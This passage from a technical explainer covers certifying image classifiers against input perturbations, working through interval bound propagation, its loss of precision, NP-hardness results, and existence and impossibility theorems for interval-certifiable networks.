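# Interval bound propagation and verified perturbation analysis: how networks are certified, and what it costs on large image models

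## What does it mean to certify a network against every perturbation in a set?

Verified perturbation analysis is a family of methods that compute guaranteed limits on a neural network's output while its input varies within a stated range. *Don't Lie to Me! Robust and Efficient Explainability with Verified Perturbation Analysis* (Fel, Ducoffe and colleagues, 2022) uses the term for all such methods. Other authors use "neural network verification" or "robustness certification" to mean much the same thing. The most widely studied case is image classification, where changes too faint for a person to notice, called adversarial perturbations, can make a network name the wrong object with high confidence. Testing many altered pictures may expose these failures but cannot rule them out, because even a very small range of change contains more pictures than anyone could try.

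### The network, the perturbation set and the margin

A feed-forward classifier is a chain of layers. Gowal, Dvijotham and colleagues (2018), in *On the Effectiveness of Interval Bound Propagation for Training Verifiably Robust Models*, write it as

$$z_k = h_k(z_{k-1}), \qquad k = 1, \dots, K,$$

where $z_0$ is the input (for an image, the list of its pixel values) and $z_k$ is the output of layer $k$. Some layers are affine: they compute $Wz + b$, a set of weighted sums plus constants. Fully connected and convolutional layers both have this form. Between them sit activation functions, which act on each number separately. The most common is the ReLU, $\max(0, x)$, which leaves positive numbers alone and replaces negative ones with zero. The last vector, $z_K$, holds one raw score per class, known as a logit, and the network predicts the class with the highest logit.

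The perturbation set $\mathcal{X}(x_0)$ contains every input that a claim about the image $x_0$ must cover. It is usually a ball of radius $\epsilon$ around the image, $\{x : \|x - x_0\|_p \le \epsilon\}$, and the choice of $p$ determines how to measure the size of a change:

- In the $\ell_\infty$ ball, each pixel may move by up to $\epsilon$, and all of them may do so at once.
- In the $\ell_2$ ball, the square root of the summed squared changes may not exceed $\epsilon$.
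- In the $\ell_1$ ball, the absolute changes may add up to at most $\epsilon$, so a perturbation can spend the whole allowance on one pixel.

Most of the work on images uses the $\ell_\infty$ ball, which is a box with one interval per pixel. With pixel values scaled to lie between 0 and 1, a radius of 8/255 lets every colour value shift by up to eight of its 255 steps. For a handwritten digit of 28 by 28 pixels, the box's corners alone number $2^{784}$. A proof about the box applies to every image in it, but only to those, so it often does not cover a slightly rotated copy of the same digit, because rotation can change some pixels a great deal.

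The margin of the correct class over a rival class $y$ is the difference between their scores, $z_{K,\text{true}} - z_{K,y}$. If every margin stays positive over the whole perturbation set, no allowed change can alter the prediction. A certificate for the image is a proof that every margin does stay positive, which means 999 margins on a task with 1,000 classes.

Class robustness is one instance of a more general problem. Gowal and colleagues state it as a linear condition on the outputs that must hold for every input in the set:

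$$c^{\mathsf T} z_K + d \le 0 \qquad \text{for all } z_0 \in \mathcal{X}(x_0).$$

Robustness against the rival $y$ is the case where $c$ has $+1$ at the rival's position and $-1$ at the position of the correct class, and $d = 0$. The left-hand side is then the margin with its sign reversed, and it must stay strictly negative for a certificate because zero would be a tie. The same form also covers quite different properties. In *Reluplex*, Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) studied prototype networks for ACAS Xu, a collision avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. One property they studied is that if an intruder is at least 55,947.691 feet away and flies at no more than 60 feet per second, while the aircraft itself flies at 1,145 or more, the score for the advice "clear of conflict" must not exceed 1,500. Here $c$ picks out that score, $d$ is $-1500$, and the input set is a range of physical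 distances and speeds that is not centred on an image.

Certification can also cover changes to a network's weights or training data. *Robust Explanation Constraints for Neural Networks* (Wicker, Heo and colleagues, 2022) lets the weights vary within intervals as well as the input, and bounds how far a gradient-based explanation of a prediction can change. *Abstract Gradient Training* (Sosnin, Wicker and colleagues, 2025) computes bounds that contain every set of parameters training could produce if someone tampered with a limited part of the data.

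### Why a failed attack is not a proof

We can check the condition by maximising $c^{\mathsf T} z_K + d$ over the perturbation set and looking at the sign of the maximum. Adversarial attacks attempt this maximisation by local search. Projected gradient descent (PGD), the standard attack, starts at a point in the set and takes small steps in the direction that most increases the network's error, returning to the nearest allowed point whenever a step leaves the set. It usually repeats this from several random starting points. If an attack finds an input that breaks the property, the property does not hold over the set. If it finds none, such an input may still exist, because the function being maximised has many local peaks and a search can stop on a low one.

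Gowal and colleagues give an example from MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, in which an attack that was thorough by the usual standards of testing missed a perturbation that a small convolutional network misclassified. They ran PGD for 200 steps with 10 random restarts on an image of an eight, with $\epsilon = 0.1$. The network still classified the worst perturbed image PGD found as an eight, but an exhaustive search of the same set found one that it classified as a two.

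More sampling does not solve the problem. LIME, a popular method for explaining image classifiers, switches segments of the picture on and off. Fel and colleagues calculate that a complete test with 64 segments would need more than $10^{19}$ samples. Sampling could in principle exhaust that finite set, but not an $\epsilon$-ball of real-valued pixels, which is a continuum.

The gap between attack and proof also appears in error rates over whole test sets. Verified accuracy is the share of test images that the network classifies correctly and for which a verifier finds a certificate; verified error is the remainder. Correctness is required because a network that gives the same answer to every picture is perfectly robust but useless. Gowal and colleagues report the ordinary error, the error under PGD and the verified error for ordinary training, adversarial training (which adds attacked images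 to the training data) and two forms of certified training (which trains the network on a bound on its worst-case loss). One certified method comes from Wong and colleagues, and the other uses interval bounds. On MNIST at $\epsilon = 0.3$, a large perturbation, the best models had the following error rates.

| Training method | Error, no perturbation | Error under PGD | Verified error |
|---|---|---|---|
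| Ordinary | 0.65% | 99.63% | no useful bound |
| Adversarial | 0.70% | 3.73% | no useful bound |
| Certified, Wong and colleagues | 13.52% | 26.16% | 26.92% |
| Certified, interval bounds | 1.66% | 6.12% | 8.05% |

The true worst-case error of each network lies between the values in its last two columns. For the network trained with interval bounds, those values are about two percentage points apart. The adversarially trained network has a lower error under attack, and its true worst-case error may also be lower, but the verifier could not prove any upper bound below 100% in the time allowed. Its true error could therefore be anywhere from 3.73% to 100%.

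Verified error can also overstate a network's vulnerability, because it counts unresolved images as errors. Gowal and colleagues gave an exact solver ten minutes per image. If it timed out, they tried an approximate method that needed less computation, and they counted the image as an error if that failed too. For a small network trained by the method of Wong and colleagues, 58 of the 10,000 test images timed out at $\epsilon = 0.3$, which could inflate the verified error by at most 0.58 percentage points. Exact solvers rarely finish on larger networks, so unresolved images can make up much more of the verified error.

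### Proved, refuted or unknown

A verifier is sound if it never reports a false property as proved. It is complete if, given enough time, it gives a definite answer for every property. Neither is worth much alone, because a program can be sound by always returning "unknown" and can always give a definite answer by guessing. Sosnin and colleagues use "verification" for methods that are both sound and complete, and "certification" for those that are sound but incomplete. This distinction is sensible, but most work on bounds ignores it. Gowal and colleagues, for example, report "verified" error rates that rest on incomplete methods.

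Sound but incomplete methods work because a proof does not require the exact maximum of $c^{\mathsf T} z_K + d$. Any number that provably lies above the maximum will do, provided that it is itself below zero. Call the true maximum $M$. An attack supplies a value $a$ that some real input attains, so $a \le M$. A bounding method supplies a limit $b$ with $M \le b$. There are then three possible outcomes:

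- If $b < 0$, the property holds for every input in the set: proved.
- If $a > 0$, the attack has found a counterexample: refuted.
- If $a \le 0 \le b$, neither conclusion follows: unknown.

Suppose the true worst margin over the set is $+0.4$, but a loose method can guarantee only that it stays above $-1.1$. The network is robust at that image, but the method cannot prove it. A negative lower bound doesn't prove that the network fails either, because there may be no input in the set that produces such a low margin. Vorobyov and Ilyushin (2026), in *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism*, describe the same outcomes in the terms of logic solvers, which search for a counterexample. An unsatisfiable query (UNSAT) means that no counterexample exists and the property holds, while a satisfiable one (SAT) comes with an input that violates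 it.

### Why exact answers are expensive

A complete verifier for ReLU networks can work by splitting the problem into cases. Each ReLU is either active, so that it passes its input through, or inactive, so that it returns zero. Fixing the state of every ReLU makes the network a linear function and the search for a counterexample a linear program, which can be solved in polynomial time. Katz and colleagues prove their own algorithm complete with essentially this strategy, splitting on every ReLU until none is undecided and then solving each case. The difficulty is that $n$ ReLUs can produce $2^n$ cases. The ACAS Xu networks, tiny by the standards of image classification, have 300 ReLUs each, which allows about $2 \times 10^{90}$ combinations.

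Even a cleverer algorithm probably couldn't avoid the explosion in the worst case. Katz and colleagues argued that the problem is NP-complete, meaning it belongs to a large class of problems for which nobody knows an algorithm that is always fast. They translated 3-SAT, a classic NP-complete problem, into a network. A 3-SAT formula consists of clauses with three true-or-false variables each (some of them negated), and the question is whether some assignment makes every clause true. In the translation, each variable becomes an input, a few neurons per clause output 1 if at least one of its terms is true and 0 otherwise, and the final neuron adds up these outputs. The formula has a solution exactly when some input makes that sum equal the number of clauses. An algorithm that could always determine quickly whether such an input exists could therefore also solve 3-SAT quickly.

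The original proof had gaps, as Sälzer and Lange (2021), in *Reachability Is NP-Complete Even for the Simplest Neural Networks*, pointed out. Inputs to a network are real numbers, so the translation has to force them to behave like 0 or 1. Katz and colleagues added a small subnetwork for this purpose that computes $\max(0, \epsilon - x) + \max(0, x - 1 + \epsilon)$, where $\epsilon$ is just a very small constant, and required its output to lie between 0 and $\epsilon$. But every $x$ between 0 and 1 meets that requirement, so the subnetwork excludes nothing. Sälzer and Lange replaced it with

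$$\max\left(0, \tfrac12 - x\right) + \max\left(0, x - \tfrac12\right) - \tfrac12,$$

which equals zero only at $x = 0$ and $x = 1$. They also repaired the other half of the proof, which has to show that one can check a proposed solution quickly. Katz and colleagues had taken the input itself as the thing to check, although nothing guaranteed that a short description of it exists. Sälzer and Lange used the on-off pattern of the ReLUs instead.

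The corrected result is stronger than the original claim. The problem is NP-hard even for networks with a single layer and a single output, but it can be solved in polynomial time if the number of ReLUs has a fixed limit. The NP-complete problem is deciding whether a counterexample exists. A robustness certificate must prove that none exists, which is at least as difficult because no single input can serve as the proof.

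Exact verification is hard in the worst case, but it can still work well on particular networks. Katz and colleagues found that their algorithm could ignore many ReLUs during the search, and they proved several properties of the ACAS Xu networks. Gowal and colleagues ran an exact solver on moderately sized image classifiers. For a network with 1.8 million hidden units, trained on a downscaled version of ImageNet (a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes), the solver was too slow, so they relied on interval bounds alone. Most work on large networks also gives up completeness and computes an outer bound, a simply shaped region that contains every output the network can produce over the perturbation set, along with some that it cannot. Computing such a bound takes polynomial time and stays sound, but it leaves more cases undecided.

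### Where the methods came from

Network certification uses techniques that predate it. Interval arithmetic, which calculates with ranges instead of single numbers, dates back at least to Teruo Sunaga's work in 1958. Abstract interpretation, a technique for analyzing computer programs, tracks a simple region through a program so that at each step the region contains every state the program could reach. The same idea applies to neural networks because they are programs with a very regular structure.

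Solver-based verifiers became prominent in 2017. Earlier dedicated tools had handled networks with one hidden layer of 10 to 20 neurons. Katz and colleagues extended the simplex method, a standard algorithm for linear programs, with rules for ReLUs. Ehlers and others used linear programming or mixed-integer programming, which can use whole-number variables to record whether each ReLU is on or off. These methods gave exact answers, but Fel and colleagues note that they struggled even with small networks and image datasets.

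In 2018 the emphasis shifted to bounds. Gehr and colleagues applied abstract interpretation to neural networks, and several groups, including Wong and Kolter, Weng and colleagues, and Zhang and colleagues, replaced each ReLU with linear bounds that require much less computation. Gowal and colleagues returned to plain intervals, the crudest bounds, and obtained some of the best verified error rates of the time by training the networks to suit them.

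## How does interval bound propagation work, and where does it lose precision?

Interval bound propagation (IBP) computes a lower and an upper limit for every neuron, layer by layer, from a network's input to its output. For a pixel with value $x$, the limits are $x - \epsilon$ and $x + \epsilon$. The limits at each layer form a box, from which IBP computes a new box containing everything the next layer can produce. Because every step is sound, the final box contains every score vector that an image in the perturbation set can lead to.

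### Affine layers and activations

Suppose a layer computes $y = Wx + b$ and its inputs satisfy $l \le x \le u$. An output is smallest when every input with a positive weight sits at its lower limit and every input with a negative weight at its upper limit. Let $W^+$ keep the positive entries of $W$ and $W^-$ the negative ones, with zeros elsewhere. The new limits are

$$l' = W^+ l + W^- u + b, \qquad u' = W^+ u + W^- l + b.$$

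Suppose a neuron computes $2x_1 - 3x_2 + 1$, with $x_1$ in $[0, 1]$ and $x_2$ in $[-1, 2]$. Its lower limit is $2 \cdot 0 - 3 \cdot 2 + 1 = -5$ and its upper limit is $2 \cdot 1 - 3 \cdot (-1) + 1 = 6$.

The same calculation has a second form, which describes each interval by its centre $\mu = (u + l)/2$ and its radius $r = (u - l)/2$:

$$\mu' = W\mu + b, \qquad r' = |W|\, r,$$

where $|W|$ replaces every weight by its absolute value. In the example the centre is $2 \cdot 0.5 - 3 \cdot 0.5 + 1 = 0.5$ and the radius is $2 \cdot 0.5 + 3 \cdot 1.5 = 5.5$, which again gives $[-5, 6]$.

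Some sources count four evaluations per layer and others count two because they use different forms. The first form needs four matrix products, since both $W^+$ and $W^-$ multiply both $l$ and $u$. The second needs two, one with $W$ and one with $|W|$. Gowal and colleagues use the second form for affine layers and estimate that IBP takes roughly as much computation as two ordinary passes through the network. A fully connected layer with $n$ inputs and $m$ outputs normally takes $nm$ multiplications, so IBP takes about $2nm$. The first form would need no more than that if the software skipped the zeros in $W^+$ and $W^-$, but ordinary dense matrix routines don't skip them.

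Activation functions are easier to bound. If the function never decreases, as with the ReLU, the sigmoid and tanh, its smallest output comes from the lower limit of the input interval and its largest from the upper limit, so IBP applies the function to both. An interval $[-1, 3]$ becomes $[0, 3]$ after a ReLU. A function that changes direction needs slightly more care. GELU, a smooth relative of the ReLU, has a minimum of about $-0.17$ near $x = -0.75$, so if the input interval includes this point, the output's lower limit must be that minimum. *Floating-Point Neural Networks Are Provably Robust Universal Approximators* (Hwang, Lee and colleagues, 2025) notes that exact intervals take little computation for any function of one variable that changes direction only a limited number of times.

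### From output intervals to a certificate

At the last layer, IBP gives an interval for each class score. Gowal and colleagues combine these into a vector of worst-case logits, with the correct class at its lower limit and every other class at its upper limit. If the correct class has the highest score in this vector, the image is certified. The vector can also be used in the training loss.

This test can be needlessly strict because it bounds the correct score and the rival score separately, even though both depend on the same neurons in the previous layer. Suppose the last hidden layer has one neuron $h$ in $[0, 2]$, the correct class scores $3h + 1$, and a rival scores $2h$. Their intervals are $[1, 7]$ and $[0, 4]$, so the rival appears able to win by $4 - 1 = 3$. But the rival's lead is actually $2h - (3h + 1) = -h - 1$, which never exceeds $-1$.

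Gowal and colleagues avoid the loss by merging the last affine layer with the margin, a step they call elision. If $z_K = Wz_{K-1} + b$, then

$$c^{\mathsf T} z_K + d = c'^{\mathsf T} z_{K-1} + d', \qquad c' = W^{\mathsf T} c, \quad d' = c^{\mathsf T} b + d.$$

For class robustness, $c'$ is the rival's row of weights minus the correct class's row. IBP bounds this single expression over the box for $z_{K-1}$, so the weights can cancel before IBP takes absolute values. Merging changes neuron $i$'s contribution to the upper bound on the rival's lead from $r_i(|w_{\text{rival},i}| + |w_{\text{true},i}|)$ to $r_i|w_{\text{rival},i} - w_{\text{true},i}|$. The bound never gets worse, and it improves by $2r_i \min(|w_{\text{rival},i}|, |w_{\text{true},i}|)$ for every neuron whose two weights have the same sign. In the example, the improvement is $2 \cdot 1 \cdot 2 = 4$, which lowers the bound from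 3 to $-1$.

### A true property that IBP cannot prove

Merging helps only with the last layer. A small network shows what can go wrong before it. Let $x_1$ and $x_2$ each lie in $[-1, 1]$, and let

$$y_1 = x_1 + x_2, \qquad y_2 = x_1 - x_2, \qquad z = \mathrm{ReLU}(y_1) + \mathrm{ReLU}(y_2).$$

Let $z$ be a rival's score, and suppose the correct class has a fixed score of 3.5.

| Quantity | IBP interval | True range |
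|---|---|---|
| $y_1$ | $[-2, 2]$ | $[-2, 2]$ |
| $y_2$ | $[-2, 2]$ | $[-2, 2]$ |
| $\mathrm{ReLU}(y_1)$ | $[0, 2]$ | $[0, 2]$ |
| $\mathrm{ReLU}(y_2)$ | $[0, 2]$ | $[0, 2]$ |
| $z$ | $[0, 4]$ | $[0, 2]$ |
| Margin, $3.5 - z$ | $[-0.5, 3.5]$ | $[1.5, 3.5]$ |

The true maximum of $z$ is 2, which follows from checking the four possible states of the ReLUs. If both are active, $z = 2x_1$, which is at most 2. If only one is active, $z$ is $x_1 + x_2$ or $x_1 - x_2$, again at most 2. If neither is active, $z = 0$. The correct class therefore always wins by at least 1.5, but IBP guarantees only a margin of at least $-0.5$, so the verdict is "unknown".

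Every interval in the table is exact until the final sum. For the sum to reach 4, both ReLUs would have to output 2. The first does so only at $x_1 = x_2 = 1$ and the second only at $x_1 = 1$, $x_2 = -1$, so $x_2$ would have to be both 1 and -1. Interval bound propagation misses this conflict because an interval gives a neuron's range but not the inputs that produce each value. Merging the last layer doesn't help here because both ReLUs enter the margin with the same sign, so nothing cancels. Linear bounds, which keep $x_1$ and $x_2$ in their formulas, certify this example.

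Interval arithmetic has two names for this loss. "Dependency problem" usually refers to a quantity that appears more than once in a calculation. *Universal Approximation with Certified Networks* (Baader, Mirman and Vechev, 2019) gives a short example in which $x - x$ is always zero for $x$ in $[0, 1]$, but interval arithmetic returns $[-1, 1]$. "Wrapping effect" is the geometric name. The first layer of the example network turns the square of inputs into a diamond with corners at $(\pm 2, 0)$ and $(0, \pm 2)$, and IBP encloses the diamond in a square with twice its area. The corner $(2, 2)$, which produces the false value of 4, is in this square but outside the diamond.

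IBP loses precision because it draws a new box after every layer, and each box adds unreachable points that the next layer's bounds must also cover. This happens even without ReLUs. In nearly the same example without them, from Vorobyov and Ilyushin, $y_1 + y_2$ equals $2x_1$ and lies in $[-2, 2]$, but IBP gives $[-4, 4]$. The loss comes from the repeated boxes rather than from using a box at all, since Mao, Müller and colleagues (2023) prove in *Understanding Certified Training with Interval Bound Propagation* that the smallest possible box around the true score differences would decide robustness exactly for any continuous classifier.

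### How fast the intervals widen

The rule $r' = |W|r$ describes the growth from layer to layer. A ReLU never widens an interval, so after $L$ affine layers the radii are at most

$$|W_L|\,|W_{L-1}| \cdots |W_1|\, \epsilon\mathbf{1},$$

where $\mathbf{1}$ is a vector of ones. If the activations are left out, the network is a chain of matrices (a deep linear network) and IBP's radii equal this product. Mao and colleagues compare them with the radii of the smallest box around the true outputs, which are $|W_L W_{L-1} \cdots W_1|\,\epsilon\mathbf{1}$. The two expressions differ only in whether the absolute value comes before or after the multiplication. Taking it afterwards lets positive and negative contributions cancel, and taking it first does not.

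Repeating the first layer of the small example shows how quickly they can separate. Let

$$H = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 1 \\ 1 & -1 \end{pmatrix}.$$

Applying $H$ twice doubles each input, so ten layers multiply the true radius by $2^5 = 32$. Every entry of $|H|$ is 1, so IBP's radius doubles in each layer and grows by a factor of $2^{10} = 1{,}024$ over the same ten layers. When every layer uses the same matrix $W$, the growth rate is the spectral radius $\rho$ of $|W|$, its largest eigenvalue in absolute value, and Vorobyov and Ilyushin give the width after $k$ layers as $O(\rho^k)$.

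Real layers have hundreds of neurons, and there cancellation matters far more. Mao and colleagues define tightness as the radius of the smallest box divided by IBP's radius, so that 1 means exact and values near 0 mean very loose. For a linear network with two layers, $d$ neurons between them and independent, normally distributed weights with mean zero, the ratio of the expected radii is

$$\tau(d) = \frac{\sqrt{\pi}\;\Gamma\!\left(\tfrac{d+1}{2}\right)}{d\;\Gamma\!\left(\tfrac d2\right)} \approx \sqrt{\frac{\pi}{2d}},$$

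where $\Gamma$ is the gamma function, which extends factorials to fractions. At $d = 500$ this is about 0.056, so the intervals are some 18 times too wide on average. Depth compounds the loss. With $L$ layers and at least $d$ neurons in each internal one, the ratio is at most $\tau(d)^{\lfloor L/2 \rfloor}$, so six layers of this width make the intervals more than 5,000 times too wide. Smaller initial weights do not help, because they shrink both boxes by the same factor.

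These formulas describe random linear networks, but measurements on trained ReLU networks look similar. Mao and colleagues trained a four-layer network on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes, with adversarial training at $\epsilon = 2/255$. The network's tightness, calculated for very small boxes around the images, was 0.001. Vorobyov and Ilyushin replaced more precise intermediate bounds with IBP in MNIST networks and found that the effect depended on depth. At $\epsilon = 0.02$, the lower limits on the output moved by up to 5.64 in a network with four layers of 256 neurons and by up to 792 in one with six. The bounds were still sound, but limits that are off by hundreds are rarely tight enough to prove anything about a margin.

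IBP is exact for a linear network if no weight is negative, because then $|W| = W$. More generally, Mao and colleagues show that a two-layer linear network has exact interval bounds for every input box if and only if, for each pair of an input and an output, all the paths between them have weight products of the same sign. Applying the matrix $H$ twice violates this condition. The two paths from $x_2$ to the first output have weight products of $+1$ and $-1$, which cancel when the network is evaluated, but IBP adds their absolute values.

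The condition is restrictive. If every weight is nonzero and the network maps $d$ inputs to $d$ outputs, only $2d - 1$ of the $d^2$ signs in the overall matrix can be chosen freely. With $d = 10$, that is 19 of 100 signs. Certified training pushes networks towards sign patterns that meet the condition, which reduces their accuracy.

Narrow layers also reduce precision. Mao and colleagues consider data that vary in only $k$ directions within a much larger space of $d$ dimensions. A linear network can compress each point to $k$ numbers and then restore it perfectly. But if the $k$ directions are random and $d$ is very large, IBP multiplies the radius of a box by about $2k/\pi$ on average, while the radius of the smallest box containing the true outputs grows by a factor of about $\sqrt{2k/\pi}$. For $k = 100$, these factors are roughly 64 and 8. Even the tightest possible box therefore grows,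 although the network reconstructs each point perfectly.

### Suitable networks exist

Separate theoretical work examines whether a given network could be replaced by one that computes nearly the same function but is easy for IBP to analyse. Baader and colleagues show two ReLU networks that compute exactly the same function, which equals 1 for $x \le 0$, falls linearly to 0 at $x = 1$ and stays at 0 after that. For inputs in $[0, 1]$, IBP returns $[0, 1.5]$ for one network and the correct range, $[0, 1]$, for the other.

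Two formulas for the same function show how this can happen:

$$1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(x) + \mathrm{ReLU}(x - 1) \qquad\text{and}\qquad \mathrm{ReLU}\bigl(1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(x)\bigr).$$

For $x$ in $[0, 2]$, the first formula adds separate intervals and gives $[-1, 2]$. The second places one ReLU inside the other. The inner ReLU's output lies in $[0, 2]$, and subtracting it from 1 gives $[-1, 1]$. The outer ReLU then removes the negative values, which the function never takes, and leaves the exact range $[0, 1]$.

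Baader and colleagues turned this kind of construction into a general theorem. Let $\Gamma \subset \mathbb{R}^m$ be compact (closed and bounded) and let $f : \Gamma \to \mathbb{R}$ be continuous. However small a tolerance $\delta > 0$ one picks, some ReLU network has IBP limits that miss the true extremes of $f$ by no more than $\delta$, whichever box $B$ inside $\Gamma$ is the input:

$$\Bigl|\,L_B - \min_{x \in B} f(x)\Bigr| \le \delta, \qquad \Bigl|\,U_B - \max_{x \in B} f(x)\Bigr| \le \delta.$$

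Here $L_B$ and $U_B$ are the lower and upper bounds that IBP computes for the network's output on $B$. The same network must work for every box, but it may depend on $\delta$. A single point counts as a box of zero width, so the theorem includes the classical result that neural networks can approximate any continuous function on such a set.

The proof cuts the range of $f$ into horizontal slices of height $\delta/2$ and builds a small network for each slice that outputs 1 where $f$ is clearly above the slice and 0 where $f$ is clearly below. Each network is a sum of "bumps", capped at 1. A bump is a function that equals 1 on a box of grid points and drops to 0 before the next grid line. If $f$ lies well above a slice on the whole of $B$, some bump covers all of $B$ and contributes $[1, 1]$. The other bumps can only increase the sum, and the cap removes the excess. If $f$ lies well below the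 slice on the whole of $B$, every bump contributes $[0, 0]$. Only the two slices next to the minimum and the two next to the maximum can therefore add imprecision, which limits the error to $\delta$ at each end.

For the small example, the theorem guarantees that there is a network that computes $z$ to within 0.5 on the square and has an IBP upper limit of at most 2.5. That limit would prove that the rival stays below 3.5. But the proof would apply to the new network, not the original, so the theorem gives no way to certify an already trained network.

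Baader and colleagues conclude from the theorem that if a trained network is satisfactory, another network exists that is as accurate and that IBP can certify as well as a complete verifier certifies the first. If training fails to find it, they reason, either the architecture was too small or the optimiser did not succeed. This is correct (up to $\delta$), but nearly every network one could build may be too small. A grid that halves each of the 784 pixel ranges of an MNIST image has $3^{784}$ possible grid boxes, more than $10^{374}$, and the construction may need a bump for a great many of them. They leave the necessary size as an open problem. Zi Wang and colleagues later found a smaller construction with two hidden layers and extended the theorem to other activation functions, but also showed that converting an arbitrary network into a form suited to intervals is NP-hard.

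### Three points that no network can fully certify

Two years after the existence theorem, the same three researchers published an impossibility result in *The Fundamental Limits of Interval Arithmetic for Neural Networks* (Mirman, Baader and Vechev, 2021). It concerns three points on a line, labelled $-1$ at $x = -2$, $+1$ at $x = 0$ and $-1$ at $x = 2$. The sign of the network's output is its prediction. Neighbouring points are two units apart, so their neighbourhoods of radius $\epsilon$ don't overlap for any $\epsilon < 1$. The paper proves that no feed-forward ReLU network, whatever its size or shape, allows IBP to certify all three points for every $\epsilon < 1$.

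Classifying the points robustly is easy. The function

$$f(x) = 1 - |x| = 1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(x) - \mathrm{ReLU}(-x)$$

is positive everywhere between $-1$ and $1$ and negative outside. On $[-\epsilon, \epsilon]$ its true range is $[1 - \epsilon, 1]$. IBP gives both ReLUs the interval $[0, \epsilon]$, although only one can be active at a time, and so returns $[1 - 2\epsilon, 1]$. It can certify the middle point only for $\epsilon < 0.5$, about half of the radii for which the property is true.

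A better-designed network can improve on this, but a more general theorem shows that it must still fail at some radius. Let $f$ be a feed-forward ReLU network and let $N$ be a non-empty compact set of inputs that $f$ maps to the same value $v$. Then there is a box $M$ in the relative interior of the smallest box containing $N$ for which IBP's output contains $v$. (The relative interior leaves out the boundary, except in dimensions where the box has no width.) In one dimension, if $f(a) = f(b) = v$, then IBP's output for some interval strictly between $a$ and $b$ contains $v$, even if $f$ never takes that value on the interval.

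The result for three points follows by contradiction. Suppose IBP could certify all three for every $\epsilon < 1$. The network would be positive just inside $x = 1$ and negative just outside, so by continuity $f(1) = 0$, and likewise $f(-1) = 0$. By the theorem, there is an interval strictly inside $(-1, 1)$ whose IBP output contains 0. Some box around 0 with radius below 1 contains this interval. Enlarging an input box never shrinks its IBP output, so the output for this box also contains 0. IBP therefore fails to certify the middle point at that radius, which contradicts the assumption.

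The main theorem in the published version of *The Fundamental Limits of Neural Networks for Interval Certified Robustness* (Mirman, Baader and Vechev, 2022) states that no one can build a non-invertible function for which interval analysis is precise everywhere. A function is non-invertible if different inputs can give the same output, as they must in any useful classifier of photographs.

Mirman and colleagues note, however, that their theorems do not carry over in the same form to activations that fall and then rise, such as the absolute value. When $|x|$ is treated as a single operation, IBP is exact for $1 - |x|$ on every interval. But in preliminary experiments, such activations made networks no easier to train or certify.

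### Why the two theorems agree

The existence theorem allows an error of $\delta$, while the impossibility theorem allows none. For the three points, the target function can be $1 - |x|$ on $[-3, 3]$. Its minimum on $[-\epsilon, \epsilon]$ is $1 - \epsilon$, so a network from the existence theorem has an IBP lower bound of at least $1 - \epsilon - \delta$. This is positive whenever $\epsilon < 1 - \delta$, and the same condition is enough for the two outer points. With $\delta = 0.005$, IBP can certify a single network at all three points for every radius up to 0.99. To guarantee a radius of 0.999, the network must be built with $\delta$ below 0.001. Some network can be certified at any given radius below 1, but no single network can be certified at all of them.

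This makes the impossibility result less damaging than it sounds. Benchmarks use one fixed radius, usually small enough to leave space between the classes, and in that setting the existence theorem guarantees that a suitable network exists. Mirman and colleagues present the impossibility result as an explanation for the poor results of certified training at the time, when the best certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 was about 60% while ordinary networks classified over 95% of the images correctly. A lack of suitable networks cannot explain that gap, but their size and the difficulty of finding them may well do so.

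Mirman and colleagues prove a stronger result for networks with a single hidden layer, which does not depend on neighbourhoods that almost touch. They place points two units apart with alternating labels and require the network to output exactly $+1$ or $-1$ at each. For any $\alpha$ in $(0, 1]$, if there are at least $\lceil 2/\alpha \rceil + 5$ points, IBP cannot certify a radius of $\alpha$ around all of them for any ReLU network with one hidden layer. At $\alpha = 0.5$, IBP fails with nine points, even though half of the line between neighbouring points lies outside both intervals. It fails because a ReLU that switches on as $x$ increases stays on for all larger $x$, so each change of label needs another change of slope. The slopes can cancel in the function, but their absolute values add up in the interval. Nested ReLUs, as in the second formula above, can cut off this excess, but a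 network with one hidden layer has no nested ReLUs.

### Exact intervals and rounded numbers

*Expressivity of ReLU-Networks under Convex Relaxations* (Baader, Müller and colleagues, 2023) studies which functions with finitely many linear pieces can be represented by ReLU networks whose interval bounds are exact on every box. With one input variable, every monotone function of this kind has such a network, built by stacking steps made from nested ReLUs. Some convex functions have no such network, and $|x|$ is the standard counterexample.

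Both theorems above also assume arithmetic with real numbers, but computers round. Hwang and colleagues proved a stronger result for floating-point numbers, the finite set of values that a computer can represent. For any target function, continuous or not, and for most activations in use, there is a floating-point network for which interval analysis returns exactly the smallest and largest values of the rounded target on every box within $[-1, 1]^d$. So for any ideal robust classifier on floating-point inputs, there is a network that computes the same function and that IBP can certify.

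This doesn't contradict the three-point result, whose proof uses continuity to place zeros at $-1$ and $1$ and then lets the radius come arbitrarily close to 1. Floating-point numbers have a largest value below 1, and a function can change sign between that value and 1 without passing through zero. Rounding also makes addition slightly nonlinear, so the theorem holds even for networks whose activation function is the identity, which could compute only affine functions over the real numbers. It seems unlikely that anyone would train networks to exploit rounding in this way, but the theorem shows that the impossibility result depends on exact real arithmetic.

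Many methods more precise than IBP also cannot compute exact bounds in general. A convex relaxation replaces an activation function with a convex region that contains its graph, and most methods do this for one neuron at a time. Baader and colleagues show that the tightest single-neuron relaxation can be exact for every convex function of one variable, including $|x|$, but fails for the two-variable function $\max(x, y) = y + \mathrm{ReLU}(x - y)$. No finite ReLU network for this function has exact bounds on every box under this relaxation. Evaluating the function at two corners of the box would give the exact range, because the maximum never falls when $x$ or $y$ rises. *Expressiveness of Multi-Neuron Convex Relaxations in Neural Network Certification* (Mao, Zhang and Vechev, 2026) calls the general limitation the single-neuron convex barrier and investigates whether relaxing several neurons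 together can overcome it.

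## How do forward and backward linear bounds get tighter results?

Linear bounds keep the dependence on the input that interval bound propagation loses, because both limits are functions of the input:

$$\underline{a}^{\mathsf T} x + \underline{b} \;\le\; f(x) \;\le\; \overline{a}^{\mathsf T} x + \overline{b} \qquad \text{for all } x \in \mathcal{X}(x_0).$$

In *Automatic Perturbation Analysis for Scalable Certified Robustness and Beyond*, Xu, Shi and colleagues (2020) call the computation of such bounds linear relaxation based perturbation analysis, or LiRPA. The bounds lose precision only at the activation functions, because affine layers take weighted sums of linear functions, which are themselves linear. For a deep linear network, both bounds equal the network's own function, so they give the smallest possible box at any depth.

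### Two lines around a ReLU

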